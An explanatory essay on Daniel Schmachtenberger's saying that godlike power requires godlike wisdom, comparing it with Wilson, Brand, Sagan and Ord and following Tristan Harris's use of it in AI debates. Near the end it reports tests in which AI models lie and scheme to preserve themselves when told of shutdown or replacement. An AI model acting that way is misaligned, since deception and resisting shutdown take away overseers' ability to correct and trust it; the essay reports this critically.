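# Daniel Schmachtenberger's saying about the power and the wisdom of gods

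## The saying and the older warnings it resembles

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer and speaker on risks to civilisation, argues that technology is giving people something close to the power of gods, and that they will destroy themselves unless they also acquire the virtues to handle it. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the social effects of technology, has popularised a one-sentence version of the idea. On the podcast Modern Wisdom in April 2026, Harris credited Schmachtenberger, a "dear friend", with the thought that nobody can have "the power of gods without the wisdom, love, and prudence of gods", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026).

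Schmachtenberger's claim is about how long people can hold great power without much wisdom. Read literally, the sentence is false, because many people in history have held such power without much wisdom. Harris ended the same conversation with a plainer wording, saying that people who have the power of gods "need" the other three virtues. A few weeks earlier, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris had put the word "commensurate" before the virtues, which turns the saying into a rule that wisdom should grow in proportion to power. The virtues come from Schmachtenberger, who lists the same three in The Psychology Podcast's *Towards a Radical Cultural Enlightenment*.

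Schmachtenberger is a founding member of The Consilience Project, which aims to improve "public sensemaking and dialogue", according to the episode description for The Joe Rogan Experience's *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger*. "Sensemaking" here means roughly a public's ability to work out what is going on. His wider subject is what he calls the metacrisis, meaning today's many global problems seen as symptoms of a few shared causes. He often sets out his ideas in very long podcast conversations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a three-and-a-half-hour episode of The Great Simplification, he and the host, Nate Hagens, discussed how merely intelligent groups have outcompeted groups that practised wisdom and restraint.

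Harris worked at Google in 2012 and 2013 and circulated a slide presentation there. It argued that about fifty designers in San Francisco were changing humanity's mental environment and had a moral duty to get it right. The slides spread through the company, and Harris became a design ethicist, someone who studies how to design products without exploiting users' weaknesses. He later appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media that reached more than 100 million people, according to his website.

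Harris founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin, the designer who invented the endlessly scrolling web page. The non-profit campaigns for technology that serves people's interests, using media work, briefings for officials and policy proposals. It became known for its work on social media and took up AI in 2023, after people inside the AI companies asked it for help. Harris and Raskin also host its fortnightly podcast, Your Undivided Attention, on which Schmachtenberger has been a guest. The Center's *All episodes* page dates the 138th episode to July 2026.

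### Wilson's line and its versions

Long before Harris took up the saying, the biologist Edward O. Wilson was describing humans as having godlike tools and minds much older than those tools. Wilson (1929–2021) taught at Harvard, studied ants, and won two Pulitzer Prizes. His work on sociobiology, the study of the biological roots of social behaviour, earned him both a reputation and enemies.

The best-documented version of Wilson's line comes from his public discussion with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, on 9 September 2009. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Wilson, Watson reflect on past trials, future directions* (2009), the Harvard Museum of Natural History sponsored the event and the radio journalist Robert Krulwich moderated it. Most of the discussion concerned a quarrel from the 1950s, when Watson wanted Harvard to put its money into molecular biology and dismissed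 colleagues like Wilson, who classified and compared whole organisms, as "stamp collectors".

Towards the end, Krulwich asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson replied, according to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, "Yes, if we are honest and smart." He then said the real problem of humanity was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", a combination he thought "terrifically dangerous" and close to a point of crisis. He said the way out was for people to understand themselves. He complained that philosophers had abandoned the large questions of where humans come from, what they are and where they are going, and said humanity would be on thin ground until someone answered them rationally.

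People who repeat Wilson's line usually leave out the "Yes". With it, his remark means that humanity can get through the century, but only if it is honest and clever enough to see what sort of animal it is.

Reports of Wilson's exact words differ. Natasha Whitney, a student reporter in the same theatre, recorded "Middle Age institutions" and "god-like technologies" in *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*. She wrote that he placed the crisis in the coming decades, while Harvard Magazine reported that he described it as already approaching. The two accounts agree on the three parts and their order. According to Whitney, Wilson was talking about the challenges of the coming century, such as climate change and the loss of biodiversity.

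Seven months later Wilson used the formula again, in the first of three lectures at Harvard titled "Biodiversity and the Future of Biology". He opened by predicting that humans would "either settle down as a species or completely wreck the planet". He argued that species were dying out at 1,000 times the natural rate because of overpopulation, overharvesting, habitat destruction, invasive species and pollution, and he traced all of these to a human failure to master our own urges. The Harvard Gazette's *‘Settle down,’ warns E.O. Wilson* (2010) paraphrases him as describing a humanity with Paleolithic emotions and medieval institutions, and with "godlike power over the natural world". The words "over the natural world" make the claim much narrower, since Wilson was talking about the power to clear a forest or empty a sea.

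Wilson told the audience that "this is a problem that can be solved," and his remedy was also narrow and cheap. He proposed that all nations together spend one-thousandth of their gross domestic product, once, on protecting the places richest in species and large tracts of rainforest. He thought this would save half the species on the planet.

Wilson used the formula in print in his 2012 book *The Social Conquest of Earth*, which is about how social life evolved in insects and humans. He wrote that people had created "a Star Wars civilization, with Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". The Paleolithic is the older part of the Stone Age, so replacing "Paleolithic" with "Stone Age" does not change the meaning.

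Another version does change the meaning. In it Wilson imagines a wiser intelligence seeing humanity as a chimera, a creature made of mismatched parts, with "Stone Age emotion, medieval self-image, and godlike technology". He adds that the mixture makes humanity "unresponsive" to the things its long-term survival most depends on. The website Quotewise attributes the passage to Wilson but gives no book or date, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the Harvard remarks. This version refers to self-image where the famous line refers to institutions. An outdated self-image is a mistake people make about themselves, which better science or philosophy might correct, whereas outdated institutions need political work. Wilson's answer to Krulwich appealed to self-understanding, so it fits the chimera passage better than it fits the line about institutions he had just spoken.

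### Brand, Sagan and Ord

The comparison of humans with gods is not always a warning. Stewart Brand, an American writer and editor, opened the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a 1968 guide to tools and books for people who wanted to shape their own lives, with "we are as gods and might as well get good at it". He later changed "might as well" to "have to", and the newer wording is the title of a video on Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists and other thinkers. By then Brand was thinking about climate change, and in his book *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009) he urged environmentalists to accept nuclear power and genetic engineering.

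Brand starts from the same picture as Wilson and Schmachtenberger but draws a more hopeful conclusion. To "get good at it", people have to practise, which means using the power and making mistakes with it. Whether this is sound advice depends on the size of the mistakes, because a civilisation cannot learn from a failure that ends it. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord were concerned with failures of that kind.

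Sagan gave a similar warning without mentioning gods. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), a book about the place of humans in the universe, he wrote that if people "accumulate only power and not wisdom, we will surely destroy ourselves". This is closer in substance to Schmachtenberger's saying than anything in Wilson, because both warn that power growing without wisdom leads to self-destruction. A question of Sagan's also led Harris to the saying in the March 2026 interview. Hagens had found the question in an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and asked Harris how a species survives its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Harris first mentioned the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had wondered why humans see no other civilisations in the sky, and the possibility that they all built technology they could not govern. He then quoted Schmachtenberger. Sagan's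 metaphor of adolescence is more hopeful than Schmachtenberger's metaphor of gods, because it suggests that a species will usually outgrow the danger.

Toby Ord expresses the same worry in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. He writes that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all, and lags dangerously behind" its power. In a 2019 London talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he placed the turning point at the first atomic explosion, when the threat to humanity from within first exceeded the threats from nature. Judging by the fossil record, he put the risk of such a catastrophe from natural causes, like exploding stars, at no more than about one in 10,000 per century. He judged existing man-made risks to be some 30 times larger, and emerging ones, including engineered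 pandemics and AI, about 50 times larger again, or roughly one in six over the coming century. Only the figure for natural risk rests on anything like a measurement, while the others are Ord's own judgement, and he told his audience that he did not expect everyone who read the evidence to reach them.

The figures do, however, give a precise meaning to Sagan's "surely". If the risk stayed at one in six in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be (5/6)ⁿ, which is a little under one half after four centuries and about one in six after ten. The chance of surviving forever is zero whenever the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, which is why Ord calls the present level unsustainable. Humanity could survive indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough. Ord's first task for humanity is therefore to reach what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk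 is low and stays low. This requires dealing with each threat and setting up norms and institutions that keep the risk down afterwards.

One of Ord's five reasons for caring about existential risk also concerns virtue. He writes that a humanity which gambles with its whole future shows a "staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". Prudence and wisdom are two of Schmachtenberger's three virtues. The third, love, is not in Ord's list, and neither Sagan's warning nor any version of Wilson's line mentions it.

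### Wilson and Schmachtenberger compared

The two lines are separate sayings by different people, and they make different points. Readers can easily mistake one for a paraphrase of the other because both refer to gods and technology.

Wilson names three things that humans have now and points out that their ages do not match. He does not say what to do about this mismatch, so he had to add his remarks on self-understanding and, in 2010, his conservation budget. Schmachtenberger states a requirement that anyone with this much power must also have these qualities. Nobody who accepts that requirement can be content with humanity muddling through, an outcome that Wilson's description allows and that Wilson himself half expected.

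Wilson and Schmachtenberger also disagree about the role of emotion. In Wilson's line, emotions are part of the problem, a Stone Age inheritance that people can perhaps learn to manage but certainly cannot replace within a century. Schmachtenberger makes love part of the solution. If Wilson is right about how old and fixed human emotions are, godlike love is a lot to expect of people, and a solution would have to rely more on whatever can change faster.

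For Wilson, the remedy could be to change institutions, the middle term of his line. Neither report of the 2009 discussion has him saying which institutions he meant, but people have rebuilt laws, governments and treaties many times without first becoming better people. Schmachtenberger's sentence mentions power and virtues but no institutions, so a listener who knows only the sentence could fairly conclude that the remedy is a change of character. Wilson also applies "god-like" only to technology, as a measure of strength. Schmachtenberger uses gods as the measure of goodness too, which sets a far higher standard than Sagan's plain "wisdom".

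In 2009 and 2010 Wilson's subject was the living world and what people were doing to it. He was not talking about artificial intelligence on any of the dated occasions. Harris applies Wilson's line to AI and credits him for it. In a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, another podcast transcript from The Singju Post (2026), dated eight days after the Modern Wisdom transcript, he used the "Paleolithic brain" to explain why alarming test results leave people unmoved when all they see of AI is a blinking cursor that tells them what is wrong with the washing machine. On Modern Wisdom he had quoted both Schmachtenberger and Wilson, an hour or more apart. Schmachtenberger's saying led him to call AI a rite of passage for humanity, while Wilson's led him to the slowness of institutions and the demand that government keep pace with the technology it governs.

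## Schmachtenberger's argument that power without wisdom ends in self-destruction

### The earliest wordings

Schmachtenberger used the saying in an interview on existential risk with Future Thinkers (2017), a podcast about the future of society. The podcast's episode listing dates the interview to 16 October 2017. Towards the end, according to the podcast's transcript, he said that people moving towards the power of gods must have "the wisdom and the love of Gods or you self-destruct". No earlier dated use has been found.

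He had just credited a related comparison to Barbara Marx Hubbard, an American writer on the future. In his telling, Hubbard saw the mushroom cloud from Hiroshima and thought no depiction of Zeus's lightning bolt had ever been so big. She asked Eisenhower and other generals what was good about this new power, and they had no answer.

An undated talk that Schmachtenberger gave in Encinitas, California, may be older. It took place some time after the American election of 2016, which was still on the speakers' minds. In the transcript on his blog, Civilization Emerging, he says that the power of gods without wisdom is "inexorably self-terminating". Self-termination is his term for the collapse of a civilisation through its own normal workings rather than an outside blow. He does not mention love there. He supports the point with a remark about technology surpassing humanity, which he attributes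 to Einstein. In Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, an interview from around the turn of 2016–17, he gives much the same reasoning but does not mention gods. He probably began using the comparison during 2017, though the transcripts are not enough to confirm this.

Schmachtenberger's list of virtues kept changing. In a later three-part interview, Future Thinkers' *Solving The Generator Functions of Existential Risks*, he asked for love, wisdom and "consideration". He mentioned the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, so the interview dates from 2018 or later. The website Sloww has an unsourced, undated version with "something like the love and the wisdom of gods". None of these wordings includes prudence, so the argument can't depend much on the exact three virtues that Harris repeats.

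### From better tools to self-destruction

Schmachtenberger starts from the idea that tools multiply the effects of people's choices without improving the choices. He is most concerned with exponential technology, which helps to build better versions of itself, so its power grows at an increasing rate. In October 2017 he said that such technology increases people's ability to affect things while the quality of their choices stays the same.

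He then adds rivalrous dynamics, his name for competition in which one party's gain is another's loss. Rivals harm each other directly, as in war, and harm what everyone shares by rushing to extract resources, leaving their pollution for others and spreading false information to keep an advantage. In the three-part interview he pointed out that people have been killing each other and turning farmland into desert for thousands of years, and that the Maya, Mesopotamian and Roman civilisations all fell. Those collapses were local, but today's supply chains join nearly everyone into one civilisation, so he expects the next collapse to be global.

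The last step in Schmachtenberger's argument is that more powerful technology makes the same behaviour more destructive, which he summarised in the three-part interview as "exponential suck is existential". He told the Encinitas audience that people who fight with spears kill some of their enemies, and people who clear land with axes ruin some forests. If they behave the same way with missiles and industrial fishing fleets, they can destroy the thing they are fighting over.

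Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the harm people do each year is 1% of what the world can absorb and doubles every ten years along with their power. The harm would pass the limit after about 66 years. If reformers halved the share of power that turns into harm, they would gain only ten more years. To stay under the limit for good, they would have to cut that share as fast as power grows. This explains why Schmachtenberger has so little patience with small improvements.

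The example depends on two assumptions that may be false: that harm grows as fast as power, and that the world's capacity to absorb harm stays fixed. Technology can also repair or prevent damage, and Schmachtenberger himself said in the 2016–17 interview that the tools for an economy that recycles its materials are arriving just as the old economy becomes unworkable. He also cited Japan and some Scandinavian countries, where populations stopped growing without compulsion once people were richer and better educated. Exponential growth sometimes levels off, and he has not shown that it can't in this case.

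### The multipolar trap

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each party does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. For example, ten tribes might share a forest. A tribe that fells a tree gets timber worth ten baskets of food, but all ten tribes then lose two baskets each through lost game and eroded soil. If only one tribe fells a tree, it gains eight baskets overall. If all ten do, each gains ten baskets and loses twenty. A tribe that holds back while the other nine fell trees loses eighteen. Each tribe is better off felling whatever the others do, so the forest disappears although every tribe would have preferred to keep it.

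In October 2017, Schmachtenberger gave the example of a tree worth $10,000 as timber to someone with a family to feed. Leaving it standing benefits birds, insects and soil, but gives that person no advantage over anybody else. He told a similar story about weapons. Once one tribe discovers that it can kill its neighbours and take their riverfront, the others have to arm or lose "by default". Small tribes then band together, their rivals do the same, and the groups grow into kingdoms, nations and trading blocs. He thinks most of the more peaceable cultures ended this way.

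Nobody in these stories has to be wicked, and one wise tribe among ten cannot save the forest by restraining itself. But the tribes could save it without becoming much wiser, because a reliably collected fine of nine baskets a tree would leave any tribe that felled one worse off. Schmachtenberger would probably answer that this works best among people who know each other. In the three-part interview he said that people in a small tribe lived with and cared about anyone they hurt, whereas members of large societies hurt strangers through a purchase or a vote and never find out. Countries have a further difficulty, since no authority above them can reliably collect the fine.

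### A theory of causes without a theory of choice

Schmachtenberger thinks competition leads people to misuse power, and that modern societies also lack a good account of how to use it well. In the three-part interview with Future Thinkers, he argued that science gives them a theory of causation, which they can use to bring something about, but that they have no comparable theory of choice for deciding what is worth bringing about. He thinks some tribal peoples had the opposite problem: they had moral principles and a sense of belonging to a web of life, but they blamed disease on ghosts and lost out to people who understood causes better.

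Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Moral philosophy and law are full of theories about what to choose, and Schmachtenberger grants that game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, is one. He argues more convincingly that a theory about winning tends to prevail in practice because the winners use it. Wealth also concentrates the power to choose, since a rich person can hire others to carry out his choices, and Schmachtenberger sees no reason to expect the rich to choose well for everyone. His example of the result was Facebook, which earns more from advertising when people stay longer, so it shows them whatever keeps them there, including pictures of friends enjoying themselves without them.

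Schmachtenberger's own theory of choice starts from people's dependence on the world around them. Nobody could live without plants, or think without a language that other people made, so he concludes that a person who harms the whole also harms himself. This may well be true of humanity over several centuries, but it is often false for an individual. A company owner can get rich by poisoning a river and die long before the damage reaches him. Schmachtenberger replies that such gains look real only to people who have not traced all their effects.

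Love could fill this gap, since someone who loves strangers and future people will consider harms that never affect them. In October 2017 Schmachtenberger explained love as the effort to understand a being and then to want whatever helps it flourish. Choices based on such love would be "omni-considerate", meaning they consider everyone they affect. In Encinitas he conceded that nobody can do this fully and called it a "directional term", which makes it a much easier standard to meet than the wisdom of gods.

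Besides private virtue, he wants an economy in which no one profits by harming anyone else. In *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called for social technologies that can "guide and bind and direct the physical technologies". By social technologies he means things like language and democracy.

One of the Future Thinkers hosts objected that human nature might defeat any such system. Schmachtenberger answered that most of what people call human nature is conditioning. Armies have trained children to kill without feeling, he said, while Buddhist cultures have taught millions of people not to harm insects. If he is right, the Stone Age emotions Wilson described are less of an obstacle than they sound. But Buddhist kingdoms also went to war, so the example shows that compassion can spread widely, but not whether it can restrain a state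 with enemies.

### The generator functions

By 2021 Schmachtenberger had arranged much of this into a list of generator functions, his name for underlying processes that keep producing new catastrophic risks. The show notes for Your Undivided Attention's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), an episode of 25 June, give three:

- rivalrous dynamics, which show up as arms races and the ruin of shared resources;
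- the "subsuming of our substrate", meaning that civilisation uses up what it depends on, from the living world to people's attention;
- exponential technology.

According to the notes, he holds that any civilisation that fails to deal with all three will inevitably destroy itself. The topic list for the earlier three-part interview, reposted in Globehackers' *the only way we'll have a future*, mentions only win-lose games multiplied by exponential technology. Listing the depletion of the substrate separately makes sense, because a world government with no rivals could still exhaust its soil.

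The list is meant to stop people from treating one problem at the expense of another. In the notes' example, a campaign against elephant poaching that ignores the poachers' hunger may push them to hunt animals that are even more endangered.

### Three ways to read the saying

Read literally, the saying claims that nobody can have such power without wisdom, which is false. It can also be read as a moral rule that nobody ought to hold such power without the virtues to match. Many people would accept this rule, and it would remain reasonable even if careless people with such power happened to avoid disaster. But it is hard to follow, because a country that gives up a dangerous technology alone is in the same position as the tribe that holds back while the other nine fell trees.

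Schmachtenberger mostly means the saying as a prediction about how long such power can last. The prediction is in the words "or you self-destruct," and he supports it with his argument about rivalry and technology.

The prediction depends on how the yearly chance of catastrophe changes. If the chance in year *t* is *p*ₜ, the probability of surviving *T* years is the product of (1 − *p*ₜ) for every year from 1 to *T*. The table is an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk, and every row starts with a 1% chance per year.

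| How the yearly chance changes | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Shrinks by 1% of its value each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Shrinks by 5% of its value each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the yearly chances add up to only 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2 over all future years, so the probability of surviving forever is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. If the chance instead grew by 5% a year, as Schmachtenberger fears, the probability of surviving even 30 years would be about 50%.

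As with Ord's figures, survival depends on the risk falling fast enough. Reducing a risk by 5% a year is hard, but it is a job for competent inspectors and treaty negotiators as much as for sages. Schmachtenberger told the Encinitas audience that there are "no spaces in between" everybody winning and everybody losing, but most of the table falls between those two outcomes.

Schmachtenberger has a serious reply, based on his idea of generator functions. Suppose every risk shrinks by 5% a year, but new technologies keep bringing new risks, each starting again at 1%. Humanity has an 82% chance of getting through each one. Its chance of getting through five is about 37%, and this falls towards zero if new risks never stop arriving. Dealing with dangers one at a time is then not enough. People also have to get better at it, so that each new technology is less dangerous than the last. This is the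 most persuasive form of his argument, but it calls for steady learning, which is far less than divine wisdom.

### Nuclear weapons and the third attractor

One objection is that people have lived with a godlike weapon without using it in war since August 1945, even though the leaders who controlled nuclear weapons in that time were not especially wise or loving.

If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding it for the past 81 years. With a yearly chance of 3.6%, it would have had a 5% chance. Avoiding nuclear war for this long is good evidence against the view that unwise people quickly destroy themselves, but it does little to show that they can survive for centuries.

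Schmachtenberger replies that the post-war order faced an unusually easy problem. He said in October 2017 that the bomb was at first so hard to build that only very large states could have it, and they could watch each other. The arrangement that followed, described in the 2021 notes, combined the Bretton Woods agreements on money and trade, the United Nations, and mutually assured destruction, under which any attacker could expect to be destroyed in return. It was designed for one weapon held by a few states. Now there are more nuclear states, non-state groups can get other catastrophic weapons, and humanity is pressing against the limits of the natural world. A speaker in a Nuclear Threat Initiative transcript likewise called deterrence "an inherently risky strategy" that relied on rational people being in charge.

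The risk depends heavily on how many actors hold such power. If nine states each had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another, the total risk would be about 0.9%. With a thousand such actors, it would be 63%. But this reply also weakens the saying, because fear of retaliation is neither wisdom nor love, and on Schmachtenberger's own account it helped keep the peace for decades. This leaves him with a claim about how many people can safely hold such power, which is more plausible than the saying.

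Schmachtenberger regards mass surveillance, which a government could use to keep dangerous technology out of most people's hands, as a disaster of its own. In the 2021 episode he described two attractors, or states towards which a system tends to drift. One is oppression, for which his example was China's digital authoritarianism, and the other is chaos, which he saw in Western governments that fail to restrain the market. He proposes a third attractor, a future that avoids both, in which the people themselves manage the risks after a thorough education and with technology designed to help them. He calls this a new cultural Enlightenment.

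So far this is more a hope than an attractor, because nothing yet pulls the world towards it. It also has to survive the multipolar trap. In the three-part interview, a host asked how a civilisation not built to win wars could avoid being destroyed by one that is. Schmachtenberger began his answer with Newton's physics, which spread because it gave people better weapons and farming. By that logic, a wiser society will last only if its wisdom also makes it stronger. He had offered one reason to expect that it would in October 2017, when he said that nobody can make the best possible phone because ten competing companies each own part of the knowledge. A society that shared its knowledge could make it. But competition between those companies is a large part of why phones improved so quickly.

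## How the saying reached the public and was applied to AI

### Harris and his mentor

Tristan Harris brought Schmachtenberger's argument to a much larger audience, sometimes with the sentence about gods. In June 2021 Schmachtenberger appeared on Harris's podcast, Your Undivided Attention. The show notes introduce him as "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris" and say the hosts look forward to using his ideas in later episodes. The notes do not include the saying or mention gods. Schmachtenberger also hosted Harris on an undated episode of Collective Insights, *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*.

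Harris told Nate Hagens in March 2026 that the directors of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* had heard Schmachtenberger on Your Undivided Attention and become fans. The directors later helped make *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI that opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Harris appears in it and gave several long interviews that spring, partly to promote it.

### Why AI speeds up every race

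Schmachtenberger applied his argument to AI in a conversation with Hagens that The Great Simplification published on 17 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT launched. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whether or not the goals are good, and gave the example of an agency fighting world hunger. If its budget depends on how many people it feeds, even staff who mean no harm have a reason to favour fertilisers and pesticides that raise harvests, even when those chemicals kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea.

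AI worried Schmachtenberger more than other tools because people can combine it with nearly all of them. A nuclear weapon, he said, does not make its owner better at bioengineering or at building drones. Computing helps with both, and with designing the chips that run better AI. Military planners call a technology "dual use" if it has civilian and military uses, but Schmachtenberger called AI "omni use". A system that predicts how proteins fold may help to cure cancer, and the same knowledge may help someone to design a biological weapon. A developer with one good purpose therefore makes many other purposes easier for everyone else to pursue.

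AI speeds up races that already exist. Schmachtenberger used the plough as an earlier example, while admitting that history did not happen exactly this way. Some peoples believed in the spirit of the buffalo and would not castrate and whip an animal to make it pull a plough. Neighbours who were willing to do so grew more food, raised larger populations and survived more bad years, until their rivals had to use the plough to compete. AI puts armies, laboratories and companies under the same pressure simultaneously.

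He saw that pressure inside the AI industry too. Developers who worry least about risk reach the market first and can spend their early earnings on lobbying. Careful developers spend their money on safety analysis, and if they conclude that nobody should build the product, they earn nothing and have little influence. OpenAI started as a non-profit concerned with safety, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to work more safely, but in his view both ended up racing their rivals. He thought the way out was for rivals to make agreements, but it is hard to know whether the other side is secretly breaking them.

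Hagens also worried about the Jevons paradox, in which using energy more efficiently leads people to use more of it, as the economist Jevons had noticed with steam engines. Hagens said that energy efficiency had risen by 36% since 1990 while energy use had risen by 63%. Those figures do not show that efficiency caused the growth, since the world's population grew by about half in the same period, but the mechanism is plausible. Schmachtenberger imagined AI making unprofitable mines profitable, which would increase both economic output and environmental damage.

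AI also affects his idea of a third attractor. He expects environmental damage to come faster if markets direct AI. A central AI system could track that damage and plan around it, but no one could check whoever captured the system. He wants people to use computers to coordinate in some new way, much as democracy relied on the printing press. Schmachtenberger described the aim as a civilisation in which intelligence is "bound by and directed by wisdom", which leaves the design of a solution open.

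### The narrow path

Harris was making a similar case that year. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in AI and turned the results into a presentation, *The AI Dilemma*, as he recalled on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense (2026). They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The headline of an interview from the same spring in Issues in Science and Technology, *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially* (2023), continues "But Our Wisdom and Awareness Are Not". The comparison is the same as Schmachtenberger's, but without the gods. "Exponentially" is figurative, since neither wisdom nor the complexity of consequences has a unit of measurement.

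Two years later, Harris (2025) extended the comparison in *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, asking a TED audience to imagine two axes that each end in a bad future. On the first, which he called "let it rip", AI's power spreads to everybody. Every business, laboratory and sixteen-year-old can have a powerful model, and poorer countries can train their own in their own languages. Forgers, hackers and people who want to make dangerous germs get the same help, so this axis ends in "chaos". On the second, "lock it down", a few regulated companies keep control. That makes crime harder but gives a handful of companies and governments enormous wealth and power, so this axis ends in "dystopia". Between the two runs the narrow path, where "power is matched with responsibility at every level".

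Harris's picture closely resembles the choice between oppression and chaos that Schmachtenberger described in 2021. Harris even used the word "attractor", although he did not name Schmachtenberger in the talk. His proposals were much more modest than Schmachtenberger's call for a system wiser than democracy or capitalism. He asked for limits on AI companions for children, product liability for developers, protection for whistleblowers and safeguards against mass surveillance. In describing the path, he also asked for responsibility instead of wisdom, love and prudence. Responsibility is easier to enforce because a court can make a company pay for the harm it causes.

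In June 2025 the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Your Undivided Attention* discussed the narrow path again, with Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who starts from the case for innovation. The phrase "narrow path" appeals to people with different priorities partly because it doesn't specify how much openness or control is right.

Harris acknowledged that the path also depends on people being able to control AI. If nobody can control a system, it matters much less whether its owner is responsible. The written version of his talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, describes tests in which models "lie and scheme to preserve themselves" when told they will be shut down or replaced.

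Harris thinks people can reach the path if they all see the danger clearly. At TED he argued that someone who believes the race is inevitable will join it, but that people who know everyone else also rejects it will look for another way. He hoped *The AI Doc* would have the effect of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. On Making Sense he said that *The Day After* left President Reagan depressed for weeks and helped make his later talks with Gorbachev possible.

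Shared knowledge is enough to stop a race if each side would rather hold back as long as the others do. This may be true of AI that nobody could control, because it would harm the winner too. It is less likely to be true of AI that replaces workers or improves surveillance, because the winner would gain something. Rivals can then understand the situation fully and still have a reason to race, like the ten tribes cutting down their forest.

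### A rite of passage

Harris used the saying itself in two interviews in the spring of 2026. In the first, with Hagens for The Great Simplification, he explained it with the example of a young engineer adjusting a social media feed. The feed affects people in twenty ways, including their attention, identity and relationships, but the engineer is thinking about only three of them. The other seventeen effects happen anyway. Harris made up the numbers. In this example, wisdom is partly knowing what a product does to people, and a company can learn more about that through research and testing.

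The second interview was with Chris Williamson, the host of Modern Wisdom, in Austin during the South by Southwest festival. The Singju Post (2026) dates its transcript to 2 April. Harris distinguished intelligence from wisdom. He said intelligence finds the shortest path to a goal, which may involve persuasion or deception. He then quoted Schmachtenberger's saying and called AI "a rite of passage for humanity".

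To support this, he asked what grade humanity deserved for looking after the technology of the Industrial Revolution. In the 1930s the chemical company DuPont promised better living through chemistry. It and others produced useful new materials, but also "forever chemicals", which hardly break down and which Harris said would cost more than the world's GDP to clean up. People later built social media expecting it to create the best-informed society in history, and he thinks it clearly did not. In both cases, people spread a technology before they understood it. But humanity has survived both mistakes, and at TED Harris praised how countries dealt with the hole in the ozone layer, another product of industrial chemistry. This record justifies a poor grade, but a prediction of self-destruction also depends on AI being different from these earlier technologies.

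Harris thinks AI is different because all science and technology depend on intelligence. An advance in rocketry does little for biology, as he had said at TED, whereas automating intelligence would speed up new science, technology and weapons at once. He had asked that audience to imagine a new country with a million Nobel Prize-level scientists who never sleep, and reminded them that the Manhattan Project had about fifty at that level. Progress will not be equally fast in every field, because a computer can check a proof quickly while a new drug still has to go through trials in patients. Even so, people would have less time to learn from one dangerous technology before the next arrived, and Schmachtenberger's argument is most persuasive in that situation.

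In a rite of passage, young people prove that they are ready for adulthood. For Harris, the test is whether humanity can give up racing for short-term advantage. He told Hagens that with AI the "long term is short term", meaning that the racers will soon face the consequences themselves. He also quoted Schmachtenberger's slogan "enlightenment or bust". But in most rites of passage, elders set the test and can stop it if it goes wrong. Harris, who told the TED audience "We are the adults", accepts that nobody has this role for AI.

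On Making Sense, he called AI a "maturity test" and compared it to the marshmallow test, in which a psychologist offers a child one marshmallow now or two for waiting. If people deal with the dangers first, they can enjoy the full benefits later. Unlike the child, however, an AI company has competitors, who may take the benefits if it waits.

In the same conversation, Harris argued that the benefits of AI cannot cancel its dangers. A cancer drug will not stop an engineered pathogen, but the pathogen could destroy the world in which the drug was useful. This is true of cancer drugs, but some benefits do reduce the dangers. Sam Harris mentioned that Anthropic was withholding a model from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and was giving it first to companies such as Microsoft. The ability that would help an attacker can also help those companies repair their software.

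Similar language appeared elsewhere without Schmachtenberger's name. Four days after the Modern Wisdom transcript, Danaylov (2026) asked in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* whether people have "godlike responsibility" to match their godlike technology. He was introducing a conversation about a hopeful book on abundance by Kotler and Peter Diamandis, one of the optimists in *The AI Doc*.

### Can wisdom be programmed?

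Soon after Harris quoted the saying, Williamson asked him, "Why can't wisdom be programmed too?" Harris answered that in some ways it can. He said wisdom comes from asking critical questions about how a technology should work. For example, designers who understood the weaknesses of the human brain would leave out autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. He suggested that ending both autoplay and the endless swiping on dating apps would leave people noticeably calmer when they met. He also blamed these features for falling test scores around the world, although school closures during the pandemic lowered scores too.

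Any company could remove autoplay, but one that did so alone would lose users to its rivals. Harris therefore wanted a rule for all of them, and Williamson suggested a moratorium. This fits Harris's view that wisdom involves restraint. He had told the TED audience that every tradition defines it that way, and in March 2026 he credited the line to Schmachtenberger. But a legislature could ban autoplay whether or not designers became wiser.

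Harris had answered a question about the people who design technology, but Williamson may have been asking whether developers could make AI itself wise. Hagens asked Schmachtenberger that question in 2023, and Schmachtenberger said it was the question of alignment, or how to make very capable AI pursue the right goals. He argued that only a group whose own goal was "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could build a superintelligence with that goal. Companies need profits and countries want advantages over each other, so he expects them to build AI that serves those narrower aims.

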